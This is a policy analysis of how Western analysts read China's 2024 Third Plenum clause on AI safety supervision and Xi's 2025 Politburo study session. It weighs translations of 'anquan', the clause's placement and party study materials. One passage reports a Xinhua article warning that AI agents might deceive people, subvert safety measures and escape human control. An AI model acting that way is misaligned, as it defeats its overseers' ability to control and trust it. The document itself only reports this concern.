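# How Western analysts read China's 2024 Third Plenum and 2025 Politburo study session on AI risk

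## The two documents and the two ways of reading them

In July 2024 the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party called for a system to supervise the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), in half a sentence of a long programme of economic and social reform. In April 2025 Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, told the Politburo, the party's top two dozen officials, that AI brings "unprecedented" risks as well as unprecedented opportunity. Western analysts of Chinese policy have since disagreed about what the two statements reveal. Some think China's top leaders have come to share the fear, common among Western AI researchers, that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Others see stock phrases in texts that are mainly about industrial growth and independence from foreign technology.

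### The Third Plenum and its Resolution

The Central Committee has 205 full members and 167 alternates. The party's constitution requires a plenum, a meeting of the whole committee, at least once a year. On paper the Central Committee is the party's highest authority and selects the Politburo. In practice, according to Brookings' *Purges, personnel, and policy*, a few senior leaders decide the committee's membership in private. By custom the third plenum of each five-year term deals with the economy. Xi postponed the latest one from 2023, and it met from 15 to 18 July 2024.

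The Third Plenum adopted a Resolution, a reform programme with a 2029 deadline, and the state news agency Xinhua published the full text on 21 July. Xi chaired the drafting group, with three members of the Politburo Standing Committee (the party's innermost circle) as his deputies, according to *Resolution Articulates Continuity with Incremental Reforms* (2024), a client note from the consultancy Hutong Research. The half-sentence on AI (the plenum clause) reads "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" in the party's English version.

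Officials have to act on a text of this rank. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that tracks and promotes AI safety work in China, wrote in *2024 in Review*, the annual survey in its newsletter AI Safety in China, that the government would certainly carry out the provision, though nobody could yet tell by what steps. But an analyst for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, wrote after the meeting that third plenums rarely begin anything and mostly cement and extend themes already in party policy. So the plenum clause can oblige ministries to act on AI safety without being evidence that the leaders had changed their minds about it.

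### The study session and its readout

A Politburo study session is a closed meeting at which members hear a lecture on one subject. Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, began the practice in December 2002, and the Politburo has since held a session every month or two. *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (Gore, 2020) describes the usual timetable as about 80 minutes of lecture, 30 minutes of questions and discussion, and 10 minutes of closing remarks from the general secretary.

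The session of 25 April 2025 was the Politburo's second on AI, after one in October 2018. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture. Xi then spoke, mostly about chips, software, data, talent and applications. In one passage about risk, he asked for new laws and for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The public knows this from the readout, the official summary, which Xinhua published the next day as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

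Xinhua's readouts, which Gore calls "sanitised", are limited evidence. They name the topic, the lecturer and some of those present, include selected parts of the general secretary's remarks, and leave out the discussion. The party occasionally publishes the full remarks later, as it did in August 2020 with Xi's speech to a November 2015 session on Marxist economics. Until it does the same with the April 2025 speech, outsiders cannot know whether anyone in the room asked about AI systems escaping human control, or what Zheng would have answered.

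The readout gives the line that the leadership wants officials to follow. *High Politics in China* (2026), the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution's survey of a year of these meetings, treats them as authoritative on priority issues for that reason. An anonymous writer for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds that the sessions normally settle and broadcast views the leader already holds, and only sometimes announce action. In 2021, for example, the industry ministry quoted a 2019 study session in its guidance on blockchain. The Resolution carries more formal weight because it sets a deadline and a duty to implement. The readout is closer to Xi's own words, though edited, and assigns the work to no ministry.

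Yiyi Lu observed in *The Collective Study Sessions of the Politburo* that because the sessions are so symbolic, groups in Chinese society can take a topic as the leadership's blessing for policies they already favour, and use it to legitimise their agendas. Foreign researchers may also be tempted to read their own views into a session, whether they have spent years hoping that Beijing would worry about AI or warning that it never will.

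### Why it matters abroad what Beijing fears

Western AI researchers use "catastrophic risk" to mean the risk that advanced AI causes mass harm. People might misuse a system, for instance to design a pathogen, or the system might act in ways that its makers can no longer direct or stop, which the literature calls loss of control. Scientists disagree sharply about how likely such harm is and how soon it could happen. In *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sets that dispute aside and asks only whether Chinese scientists and officials share the worry.

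Whether China's leaders fear losing control of AI affects whether an agreement with China is worth seeking. The United States and China are the two leading AI powers, and each suspects that the other would use a pause to catch up or pull ahead. A government that fears loss of control has its own reason to keep to limits on dangerous systems. A government without that fear would see no benefit in the limits, so the other side would have to rely on verification and pressure alone. Sheehan thinks binding agreements are unlikely either way. He is more hopeful about narrow technical cooperation and cites the Cold War, when the United States shared technology for preventing accidental nuclear detonations with the Soviet Union because it was safer if its adversary had it too. Nothing comparable exists yet for AI, and he thinks even this kind of cooperation requires "mutual recognition of a common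 threat".

An American negotiator who overestimates Beijing's fear of AI risks may offer restraint and get only slogans in return, while one who underestimates it may never make an offer China would have accepted. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, has written flatly that China cares about the same safety risks as his own side. If he is right, much Western pessimism about talks is misplaced.

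### What *anquan* can mean

Clark's claim depends on the Chinese word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". Officials have applied it to AI in several largely unrelated senses.

The oldest in regulation is content security: keeping a system from producing or spreading material that the party considers dangerous. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet and content regulator, issued rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes that required companies to carry out *anquan* evaluations, which were meant to stop politically sensitive or otherwise illegal content. The CAC's later standards for generative AI are more detailed. According to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), by the researcher Alex Colville, developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, refresh it monthly, and guard against 31 listed risks. Some of these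 risks would be familiar in any country, but violations of "core socialist values" come first on the list. A body involved in drafting the standard also helped write a set of sample questions that treats talk of Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity.

*Anquan* can also mean cybersecurity, such as protecting a model or network from attack, or concern who owns and controls the technology. Party leaders have said for years that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable", and Sheehan concluded from the contexts that they had in mind national security and sovereign control more than the technical behaviour of the systems. "Controllable" is as ambiguous as "safe". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's July 2026 speech to the World AI Conference, lists political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic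 technology among the meanings "control" has had in Chinese AI policy.

*Anquan* can also mean safety in the ordinary sense of preventing accidents, as when a Chinese official speaks of safety in mines or chemical plants. This sense matters most for the plenum clause. *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (Colville 2024), based on a September 2024 interview with Sheehan, is the clearest statement of the view that the party's usage has moved. Sheehan said that until about the middle of 2023 the party treated AI regulation as a matter of managing public opinion and left it to the CAC, and *anquan* mostly meant ideological, political and content security. After ChatGPT, he said, the Politburo and the Central Committee wanted more direct control because they had begun to see AI as a question of national power. Over the following year he saw "AI safety" (人工智能安全) appear in official texts in a sense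 closer to the Western one. He based this on the wording of the Resolution and some of the explainers that followed, which tended to group AI safety with large-scale industrial safety or to use vocabulary that the party had earlier reserved for major industrial accidents. He added that deepfakes would fall outside this new sense and remain a compliance matter for the CAC.

This is an inference from vocabulary, and Sheehan claimed only that the scientific communities of China and the West might now be talking about the same thing. Asked what the leaders themselves understand about AI, he answered that "we don't really know". The argument also has a gap, because an official who groups AI with industrial accidents may be picturing a failure in a power grid or factory that runs on AI. Such a failure would be serious, but it is very different from a system that resists being switched off.

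Colville took the sceptical side ten months later. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed a safety pledge in December 2024, which Western observers had welcomed as a sign of convergence, also contributed to the CAC standards, so he takes the standards as the better guide to what the signatories meant by "safety". This is strong evidence about the regulator and the firms, but weaker evidence about the Resolution and Xi's speech, because neither came from the CAC and offices of one state can use the same word differently. Much of the dispute between the two camps is over whether the top leaders use *anquan* as their internet regulator does or as their emergency planners do.

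### The readings and who holds them

The endorsement reading is that the two texts show China's top leaders take catastrophic AI risk seriously. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment comes close to this view in DigiChina's *Forum* on the April 2025 session, where he says Xi acknowledged AI safety concerns more directly than he had before. The anonymous ChinaTalk writer goes further and says the ideas of safety-minded Chinese scientists resonate with the party's top leaders.

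The boilerplate reading is that the safety passages are routine and the message is in the rest of the text. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, writing in the same DigiChina collection, was struck by how little the readout differed from earlier party statements, given how much the technology had changed. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute read the session as a response to American technology controls and the opening of a contest for supremacy in AI, and did not discuss the passage on risk in his short comment. Hutong Research, writing to clients about the Resolution, said Beijing still saw AI governance through a "content-centric lens".

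Many analysts fall between these two readings. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI write that Xi's speech "amplifies rather than redirects" the existing approach. On this view, the leaders are giving that approach more emphasis, but their underlying priorities have not changed. Sheehan also takes a middle position, finding a "mixed picture" in the Resolution and its explainers.

Colville's scepticism does not fit neatly into any of these. He thinks the party is sincere when it talks about safety, but uses the word to mean political control.

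Few analysts hold either reading without qualification. Singer begins his comment with the drive for adoption and self-sufficiency, and grants that the safety camp is still a minority in Chinese technology policy. Toner warns that the readout is one brief glimpse, and notes a flurry of work on rules for generative AI. The ChinaTalk writer describes encouraging signs but says that only actions will show whether the leaders are serious. China Media Project has published both views. Its *Responding to AI Risks* (2024), which appeared that September, said that AI safety was moving rapidly up the party's agenda, and the following summer it published Colville's rebuttal of the optimists.

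### A test for the evidence

Since most analysts accept the same facts, quoting more of the texts will not settle much. What helps is to ask of each piece of evidence how likely it would be if the endorsement reading were true, and how likely if the boilerplate reading were. Only a difference between the two answers separates the readings. In the notation of probability, with E for the evidence:

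odds after E = odds before E × P(E | endorsement) / P(E | boilerplate)

An analyst might start at even odds on whether China's leaders fear loss of control or are reciting a formula. If a statement is three times as likely from leaders who fear loss of control, the odds of that reading rise to three to one. A statement equally likely under both readings leaves the odds unchanged, however alarming it sounds in translation. These numbers are only an illustration, and nobody can put exact figures on the Politburo, but it is often clear enough which reading a statement favors and roughly how strongly.

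The phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" in the April 2025 readout is almost no evidence that China's leaders are worried about AI, because the party had already used it at the 2018 session and indifferent leaders would use it too. China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on AI risk from the British government's summit in November 2023, is weak evidence for a similar reason. Worried leaders would have signed, but Sheehan points out that China also feared exclusion from international rule-making and that the declaration put no new requirements on anyone. Most of the readout concerns chips, applications and self-reliance, and most of the Resolution concerns economic and social reform, with secure supply chains as one part of it. But a government can fear a technology and race to build it at the same time, as several Western companies say they are doing, so this emphasis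 on development counts against the endorsement reading less than it first seems to.

Repetition also adds little evidence, because officials routinely copy the leader's wording. If ten ministries repeat one of Xi's phrases, that is closer to one piece of evidence than ten.

The middle position complicates the test, because an analyst who believes in amplification would also expect stronger wording about old priorities. To favour endorsement over amplification, a text or an act would have to include something the old priorities do not explain. One example would be a rule requiring developers to test their models for catastrophic capabilities before release, since it would cost companies money and do nothing for censorship or self-reliance. Sheehan listed such testing requirements, along with a Chinese counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, among the signs to watch for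 after the Third Plenum.

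## The wording and placement of the Third Plenum clause

The twelve-character plenum clause, 建立人工智能安全监管制度, comes at the end of the 51st of the Resolution's 60 tasks, as the second half of a sentence that begins with cybersecurity. The party's translators translated it as "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translated it more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". China Brief's *Wolf Worriers* (2024), the Jamestown Foundation's analysis of the plenum, uses "AI safety regulatory system".

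### Oversight, supervision or regulation

The Chinese clause is a verb followed by a string of nouns: establish (建立), artificial intelligence (人工智能), *anquan* (安全), *jianguan* (监管) and *zhidu* (制度, a standing set of rules or institutions). No preposition shows how the nouns relate, and the translators added "to ensure".

The reading of the clause depends mostly on how *jianguan* is translated, because the possible English words commit a government to different things. Oversight could be a committee that receives reports from companies. Supervision usually involves inspectors who can order a firm to correct problems. Regulation means binding rules, with penalties for firms that break them. A government that promised only oversight could keep its promise with a monitoring body and a voluntary code, while one that promised regulation would have to introduce something like compulsory testing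 or licensing.

The word *jianguan* recurs throughout the Chinese text, which the Beijing Institute of Technology (2024) reprinted in a study pack for its teachers, but the official translators rendered it differently from passage to passage. They used "routine regulation" for internet platform companies, in a sentence quoted in *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, Bit Wise's selection of extracts for ChinaTalk. They used "oversight" for medical insurance funds, "supervision" for social security funds and "monitoring" for biosafety. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also used "supervision" in its translation of Xinhua's readout of the April 2025 study session, which gives the topic as the "development and supervision" of AI.

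The passage on social security funds contains the same four characters, 安全监管, as the AI clause. There they mean supervision that keeps the money safe, so the term does not by itself imply catastrophe.

The word "oversight" does not show that the drafters wanted soft regulation either. Task 48 of the Resolution uses the same term, *jianguan zhidu*, for factories and other fixed sources of pollution. The translators again wrote "oversight system", and this one is "centered on emissions permits". A licensing regime for AI developers would therefore fit the AI clause, but so would a much weaker arrangement, because the drafters named permits as the core of the pollution system and named no core for the AI one.

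The verb is more informative. In task 51, the drafters used "establish" only for AI safety, and elsewhere wrote of improving, strengthening or raising something that already existed. In another part of the Resolution, they used "improve" for generative AI, which the CAC had already been regulating for a year. If they had regarded AI safety as a matter for the existing content rules, "improve" would have been the natural verb here too. This slightly favours reading the clause as something new. It does not show urgency, since "establish" occurs dozens of times in the Resolution, including for corporate research funds and childbirth subsidies.

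### The four mentions of AI

Bit Wise counted four places where the Resolution mentions AI, and the Chinese text confirms the count.

| Task | Section of the Resolution | What the party undertakes to do |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | High-quality economic development | Improve policy and governance for eight strategic industries, one of them AI |
| 28 | Opening up, under the Belt and Road programme of overseas investment | Build more multilateral platforms for cooperation in seven fields, one of them AI |
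| 40 | Culture, under the governance of the internet | Improve the mechanisms for "developing and managing" generative AI |
| 51 | National security, under public security governance | Establish the AI safety supervision system |

Tasks 8 and 28 mention AI as one item in a list. China Brief found it notable that the safety pledge is one of only two references in which AI stands alone. The pledge is also the only one of the four references that does not promote AI at all. Task 8 is industrial policy, task 28 is about cooperation with partner countries, and even task 40, which covers content, puts developing generative AI before managing it.

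The international mention of AI lists it with energy, taxation and disaster mitigation as a field for joint work under the Belt and Road, and does not concern safety. The safety commitment in task 51 is domestic and includes no offer of cooperation with other countries.

### Sheehan's argument from placement

In a social media thread that Bit Wise quoted, Sheehan first called the clause the "clearest indication" yet that concern about AI safety had reached the top leadership, adding, "Big deal, imho." In his article of 27 August 2024, he more cautiously called the statement "brief, but potentially consequential" and based an argument on where the drafters had placed it.

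Sheehan began with the clause's location in task 51, a subsection on "public security governance" in the Resolution's section on national security. Task 51 covers, in order, the state's response to major emergencies, disaster prevention and relief, workplace safety, food and drug safety, biosafety, cybersecurity and AI. Sheehan then observed that generative AI content is covered separately in task 40, which concerns the internet and public opinion. He concluded "with confidence" that AI safety in task 51 is not about content. From the other items in task 51, he inferred that the clause's drafters had in mind large-scale threats to public safety, similar to natural and industrial disasters or threats to public health. He did not claim to know which threats they meant or what rules would follow.

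Ruling out content control is the strongest step in the argument, and the same reasoning applies to independence from foreign technology, a sense of *anquan* that other tasks cover. Task 12 promises supply chains that China controls itself, including in chips and basic software. Task 14 promises a system to monitor and respond to risks to the security of science and technology, along with greater self-reliance in the basic conditions for research. If censorship belongs to task 40 and self-reliance to tasks 12 and 14, task 51 is left with harm from accidents, misuse or attack.

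This kind of elimination can only show that a reading is probable, because the drafters did not confine each subject to one place. Self-reliance, for example, also appears in task 18, in a passage on cross-border payments. The drafters could have meant the AI safety system to cover content as well as physical harm. But anyone who thinks the clause is only about content has to explain why they put it among items on floods and contaminated food when a suitable paragraph on generative AI already existed.

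Sheehan's inference that the threats are large-scale is less secure. Disasters and biosafety involve rare events that can harm very many people, but workplace safety and food and drug safety also cover smaller, everyday failures, such as a collapsed scaffold or a bad batch of medicine. The list supports the idea that AI can physically hurt the public, but it doesn't indicate whether the drafters expected many small AI accidents or one enormous one.

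### The cybersecurity next door

Sheehan noted that the AI clause comes immediately after the cybersecurity provision, remarked that the provision itself was vague, and moved on. In the Chinese text, food and drug safety and biosafety each have their own sentence, while cybersecurity and AI share one, separated only by a comma. The first sentence of task 51 also joins several provisions with commas, and all of those concern emergencies. This pattern suggests that the drafters saw AI safety as related to cybersecurity, which would favour a narrower meaning of protecting models and their data from attackers, and networks from attackers who use AI.

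The institutions involved support the same reading, since cybersecurity officials were at least well placed to claim responsibility for AI risk. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, issued the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, which the government later presented as its approach to AI risk. The committee also issued guidelines on the ethics and safety of AI applications in May 2026, as Jiang and Shi (2026) reported for China Daily in *Guideline calls for human-centric AI*.

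Xi's own summary is evidence against this. Xi presented the draft to the plenum on behalf of the Politburo, and his speech, *Explanation of the Resolution of the Central Committee*, picks out the measures that he or his staff thought worth naming. According to the Chinese text in the Beijing Institute of Technology pack, Xi named two of the nine measures in Task 51, the system for handling major public emergencies and the AI safety supervision system, one directly after the other. He left out cybersecurity, which would have been an odd choice if cybersecurity were the main provision and the AI clause a detail of it.

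The official English translation adds a little evidence. The word *anquan* occurs six times in the body of task 51. The translators wrote "safety" for the general emergency framework, for workplaces, and for food and drugs. They wrote "biosafety and biosecurity" for living organisms, although the Chinese has a single term, and "cybersecurity" for networks. For AI, in the second half of the same sentence as "cybersecurity", they switched to "safety". They evidently thought about the difference, but it is unclear how much weight their choice deserves, because they were writing for foreigners, many of whom by 2024 expected to read about "AI safety".

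The narrow reading is therefore possible but somewhat less likely than a broader one. The two also overlap. An AI system's attack on a power grid would be both a cybersecurity incident and a threat to public safety, and a supervisor concerned with either would want to know whether a model could carry it out.

### The client note and its "content-centric lens"

Hutong Research gave the most confident opposing account in an unsigned client note dated 22 July 2024, one day after Xinhua published the full text. The firm predicted that AI governance would focus on content regulation, noting that the commitment to improve the mechanisms for generative AI appears in a passage mostly about news propaganda and online opinion.

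According to the note, China began regulating the internet early and built a comprehensive system for doing so, and officials then carried the same approach over into their rules for AI. The note traced this logic to 2020 party guidelines that treat AI as part of the wider cyberspace environment, and called the result "path dependence". It also argued that policymakers can more easily imagine the political consequences of unpredictable AI output, given the party's long experience of managing public discourse.

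This is a sound reading of task 40 but a seriously incomplete account of the whole Resolution, because the note never mentions task 51. Its first-page summary point about a "content-centric lens" rests on one of the two places where AI stands alone, and Sheehan thought the other, task 51, was important. Because the note doesn't discuss that clause, it offers no rival interpretation of it and no reason to think it is about content. The omission may be an oversight.

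Carraway also did not mention the clause in *Tech Policy in China's Third Plenum*, an article for The Diplomat, though he covered five strands of the plenum's technology policy, from private research to foreign investment. He expected Beijing to keep balancing safety rules against innovation.

The historical part of the note still holds. The clause names no ministry, and if the CAC or bodies close to it built the new system, they might well stick to what they already knew how to build. But that is a prediction about implementation, and the drafters could have meant physical harm even if they left the work to officials who think about content first.

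### Twelve characters in twenty thousand

Suppose Sheehan is right about the category. The leaders might still have cared very little about it, and the obvious argument for that view is the clause's size. China Brief gives the Resolution roughly 20,000 characters and 336 reform measures, which makes the count simple:

12 characters ÷ 20,000 = 0.06 per cent of the text

1 measure ÷ 336 = 0.3 per cent of the measures

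The brevity of the AI clause is a poor measure of concern, because the measures around it are about as short. Without punctuation, task 51 has about 121 characters for its nine measures, an average of about 13, and the AI clause has 12. The provision on food and drug safety also has 12, although China has a history of scandals over both. Party resolutions are this brief about nearly everything outside the economy.

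The order of topics is not a much better guide to priorities. China Brief inferred them from the order and length of the passages on each topic, but warned that this is "not an exact science" and that a passage may be long only because its subject is technical. It judged that the economy came first, in sections 2 to 7, and that the longest single task was the reform of science and technology. National security comes in section 13 of 15, but the 2013 reform resolution had no section on it, and Xi told the plenum that the new draft gave it a more prominent place.

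The position of AI in Sheehan's list of hazards is only weak evidence against his reading. AI comes last, after dangers that Chinese officials have been listing for years, so a sceptic could argue that somebody added a fashionable item to an existing list. But the other hazards are among the most heavily policed in China. In the same task, the party promised retroactive investigations to establish who was to blame for workplace accidents, and a better system of responsibility for food and drugs. Officials who saw AI added to this list would therefore have reason to worry about their careers.

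Xi's decision to mention the clause in his speech is better evidence of attention than any of the arithmetic. It was the only AI measure he named, and he did not list AI among the industries to promote. But he was introducing reforms, and establishing a new system is more of a reform than improving food inspection. He could have chosen the clause because the system was new, without any special fear of the technology.

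The way the party drafted the Resolution also limits what anyone can infer about the top leaders. According to China Brief, a team of around 70 people worked on the text, drawing on 78 research reports from 55 central departments and units and on 16 regional research groups. According to Xi's speech, the party circulated the draft internally on 7 May 2024, received 1,911 suggestions and made 221 changes. The Politburo Standing Committee met three times on the draft and the full Politburo twice. The leaders therefore approved the clause and had several chances to remove it, but outsiders do not know which department proposed it, whether it was in the draft circulated in May, or whether any Politburo member gave it any attention.

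A government that supervises pension funds and factory emissions would probably set up some supervision of AI whether or not its leaders feared a catastrophe, so by the odds test the clause only slightly shifts the balance between the endorsement and boilerplate readings. Its placement is fairly good evidence, however, that the party had come to treat AI as a hazard to the public as well as a source of unwelcome speech.

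The clause does not specify which hazards it covers. An official with only task 51 to go on could test models for their ability to help someone make a pathogen, inspect robots in factories, or audit companies' defences against hackers. All three would count as public safety and fit the twelve characters. The drafters left the choice to later documents, beginning with the party's study guide to the Resolution.

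## What party explainers said the clause meant

Within days of publishing the Resolution, the party began explaining it to its members. In *Propagandizing and studying the Plenum*, the 25 July issue of his newsletter Sinocism, Bill Bishop (2024) reported that Cai Qi of the Politburo Standing Committee had launched a campaign of lectures by "Central Propaganda Teams". Party bodies had also released five publications on the plenum, including a "Study Guide" and a book of one hundred questions and answers.

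### The Study Guide and the *100 Questions*

There was more than one study guide to the Resolution, though foreign accounts tend to refer to "the study guide". Teams at two party publishers produced the *100 Questions*, according to CSIS's *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, a set of translated extracts published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Study Press is under the Propaganda Department, and the Party Building Books Publishing Press is under the Organisation Department, which manages officials' careers. A typical entry quotes a line of the Resolution, explains why the measure is necessary and lists what officials should do. The book has the party's authority but no legal force.

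The AI passage that Western analysts discuss probably comes from the Study Guide. The Economist's August 2024 article *Is Xi Jinping an AI doomer?* quotes a text that Xi "is said to have personally edited". In a talk that October, *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI more exactly described "official study materials" that Xi had co-edited with others on the Politburo Standing Committee (Ng, 2024). Neither description fits a book compiled by teams at two publishing houses.

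The editing credit is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the leaders of the group that drafted the Resolution could be listed as editors of its handbook without having worked on the paragraph about AI.

The Economist, Ng and Concordia AI all gave the passage only in English, and the Chinese original of the AI safety entry is hard to find. Bishop had not found a digital copy of the *100 Questions* when he wrote, and he found the summaries in the Securities Times, a financial newspaper, light on detail. The English accounts agree well enough to show that the passage exists and concerns AI. But without the Chinese, outsiders cannot check which sense of *anquan* the authors meant, or whether translation made the language more dramatic.

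### The Economist's quotations and where they came from

The Economist described China's elite as split between accelerationists, who want fast development, and "doomers", who believe unchecked AI threatens humanity's survival. It argued that the doomers were gaining influence and that the outcome would depend on Xi's view. As evidence of that view, it cited his letter to the computer scientist Andrew Yao and then the plenum, which it called "his clearest signal yet" that he took the doomers' concerns seriously.

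According to The Economist, the study guide tells party officials that China should "abandon uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety". The guide also says that AI must always be controllable because it will determine "the fate of all mankind", and that regulators should act before harm occurs.

The article said flatly that AI safety in the Resolution meant the technology's potential to endanger humans. This was the magazine's own interpretation, since the Resolution does not define the term. Sheehan had to infer even "large-scale threats to public safety" from the clause's placement. The article was careful in other respects, reporting that most of China's security officials thought falling behind America was the bigger risk, and that the science minister had revived an old party slogan calling development the greatest source of security.

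The line about the fate of mankind is older than the plenum. In October 2023 Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of the principles China wants in international rules on AI. The first paragraph of the Chinese text, posted by the Shanghai Development and Reform Commission as *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), includes the words 人工智能治理攸关全人类命运, "AI governance bears on the fate of all mankind".

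This sentence is milder than The Economist's version. Its subject is the governance of AI rather than AI itself, and "bears on" is weaker than "will determine". The sentence was strengthened either in the guide or in translation. The word for fate (命运) is also less ominous in official Chinese than in English, where the sentence suggests extinction. A Chinese official would probably think of Xi's diplomatic slogan about building a community of shared destiny for mankind (人类命运共同体), which contains the word and appears in the next paragraph of the Initiative.

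The demand that AI always be controllable has the same origin. Sheehan quotes the Initiative's call to "ensure that AI always remains under human control" and traces the wording to a 2021 ethics document from an expert committee of the science ministry. The guide's most alarming sentence is therefore close to a repetition of a leader's words, which is weak evidence. The one small change is that the Initiative addressed foreign governments, and the party later put similar language into training material for its own officials, with whom it had less need to be diplomatic.

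The line about growth has no such clear source, though its basic idea is standard. Xi has long paired development with security, and the Initiative asks governments to give the two equal weight. The Economist was probably right to read the line as being about AI rather than the economy in general, because Concordia AI's review of 2024 reports the same point as part of the guide's commentary on AI oversight. Telling officials to abandon reckless growth implies that some developers or local governments were pursuing it.

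Pre-emptive regulation is an even older idea. In its July 2017 national AI plan, the State Council, China's cabinet, already called for forward-looking prevention and for reducing risk as far as possible. Ng and Concordia AI report nearly the same wording in the guide.

### What other officials and the party press said

Sheehan discussed an official explainer and a follow-up article in the People's Daily, the Central Committee's newspaper. *AI Safety in China #17*, an autumn 2024 issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, summarised CAC director Zhuang Rongwen's 12 August interview with Xinhua about what the plenum meant for the internet.

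| Explanation | Standing | Risks and concerns named |
|---|---|---|
| Study guide passage, as reported by Ng and The Economist | Official training material; Xi among the editors | Growth at the expense of safety; AI that people cannot control |
| Explainer described by Sheehan | Official commentary accompanying the Resolution | Employment, privacy, "norms of international relations" |
| People's Daily article described by Sheehan | Opinion article in the party's main newspaper | Safety and controllability of general-purpose large models |
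| Zhuang's interview, summarised by Concordia AI | A regulator's account of his own plans | Leaks of personal information, fake information, violations of intellectual property |

Sheehan found that "an official explainer accompanying the decision" did not explicitly mention the frontier risks that Western researchers discuss. He does not identify the explainer further, so it may be the text that Ng and The Economist used or another of the plenum publications. The three concerns he lists from it all appear in the 2017 plan.

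The omission of loss of control is mild evidence against the endorsement reading, because party writers could have taken the vocabulary from state media. On 17 July, while the Central Committee was still meeting, Xinhua published an article on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that might deceive people, subvert safety measures and escape human control. The writers may have preferred broad terms that every ministry could accept, but in that case outsiders can learn little from the explainer about what the leaders fear.

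The People's Daily article is closer to the Western discussion. Its author stressed the safety risks of large models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and called for research into "frontier safety technology". In November the newspaper gave a full page to three expert essays on AI oversight, according to Concordia AI. One covered the risks of AI agents, including unpredictable interactions between many systems, such as a stock market "flash crash", and the manipulation of users' emotions. The newspaper's editors would not print such pieces if the subject were unwelcome. But these opinion articles, which contain the most specific language about frontier AI, are the least authoritative of the sources and a much weaker guide to the Politburo than a text issued in the party's name.

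Zhuang's interview supports those who expect the CAC to build the kind of system it already knows. He spoke first of developing Chinese models and computing power, then of guiding applications. On safety, he promised standards for testing and emergency response, and the harms he mentioned were ones his agency already polices. China Media Project read the clause in much the same way that September, interpreting the promised system through a CAC document about generated content. The document identified fake news, racially discriminatory output, data theft and threats to "ideological security" (意识形态安全) as risks, and proposed safeguards to stop harmful prompts from producing illegal material.

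Zhuang was answering questions about cyberspace, though, so he would have named cyberspace harms whatever the drafters of task 51 intended.

### Ng's case for a strong signal

Ng called the plenum text "one of the strongest public signals we've seen" that China's top leaders are concerned about AI safety. She based this on the high rank of plenum documents and on the study materials. Those materials class AI safety as a matter of public safety and national security, and urge officials to prevent risks in advance and minimise them. She left open how the government would implement the directive.

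Ng's claim is comparative, so it can be true even if the signal is weak. Before July 2024 the top leaders had said little in public about AI safety beyond a few set phrases, so a single clause with an official commentary could easily be the strongest signal so far. Ng works for an organisation that benefits when people take the clause seriously, which is a reason to check her evidence. Most of it holds up, but the calls for prevention are older than she indicated.

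Ng mentioned briefly in her talk that the study materials refer approvingly to the European Union's AI legislation, the international AI safety summits and some American AI safety standards. The party would have no reason to praise the summits, which began with the Bletchley Declaration, if it used *anquan* only to mean censorship. Nor does a desire for self-reliance explain its praise for American standards at a time when Washington was restricting China's access to chips.

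The commentary is fairly good evidence of what the clause meant, because at least some of its writers connected the clause with the Western debate on AI safety. It is weaker evidence of alarm, because Chinese policy writers often cite foreign practice to show that a new measure is normal, and European AI law covers many everyday harms as well as extreme ones.

Ng also pointed out that regulators could easily act if they did become alarmed. Developers of public generative AI services already have to file a safety self-assessment when they register with the government. Without a new law or agency, the authorities could add a question about whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Because this would be so easy, if years passed and the self-assessments still covered only politics, privacy and discrimination, the simplest explanation would be that officials were not very worried about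 weapons.

### The theory that safety passages are padding

One sceptical reply to Ng and The Economist is that only the central passages of a party document show what the leadership is really concerned with. The rest is padding, made up of performative passages, which keep the party's account of itself consistent and provide talking points, and truisms, which officials can cite later as proof that they had thought of a problem. The padding makes the central passages hard to pick out, so only experienced readers find them. On this theory, AI safety is part of the padding, and the list that puts AI beside biohazards and natural disasters means that the leaders will not act strongly on any of the three.

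The *100 Questions* lends this some support. It calls improving the social credit system "an urgent task" and cites a traditional teaching that without integrity "the world cannot be peaceful". Another entry, on high-technology industry, warns officials not to rush or create bubbles. If such books routinely use sweeping language about credit records and add cautions to industrial policy, readers should expect a sweeping and cautious passage about AI whatever the leaders fear.

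The claim about biohazards and disasters is much less convincing. Task 51 provides for retroactive investigations after workplace accidents, which would be strange if the leaders did not care about the subject. It is also hard to see why the party would hide its priorities in books it publishes to help officials carry them out.

The larger problem with the theory is that, as it stands, no text could refute it. Under the odds test, it implies that safety passages are equally likely whether or not the leaders fear AI. That may be true of a particular phrase, but the theory includes no rule for telling a truism from a central passage in advance. A reader who has already decided that the party does not fear AI can therefore put each new statement in whichever category fits that view.

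*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, quotes Xi telling the 2026 World AI Conference that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". That wording is a problem for the theory. A believer could call it performative, since Xi was speaking to foreigners at a showcase event, or a truism if he had said it to party officials in Beijing. But truisms tend to stay the same, and this one is much more specific than a promise to "ensure the safety of artificial intelligence".

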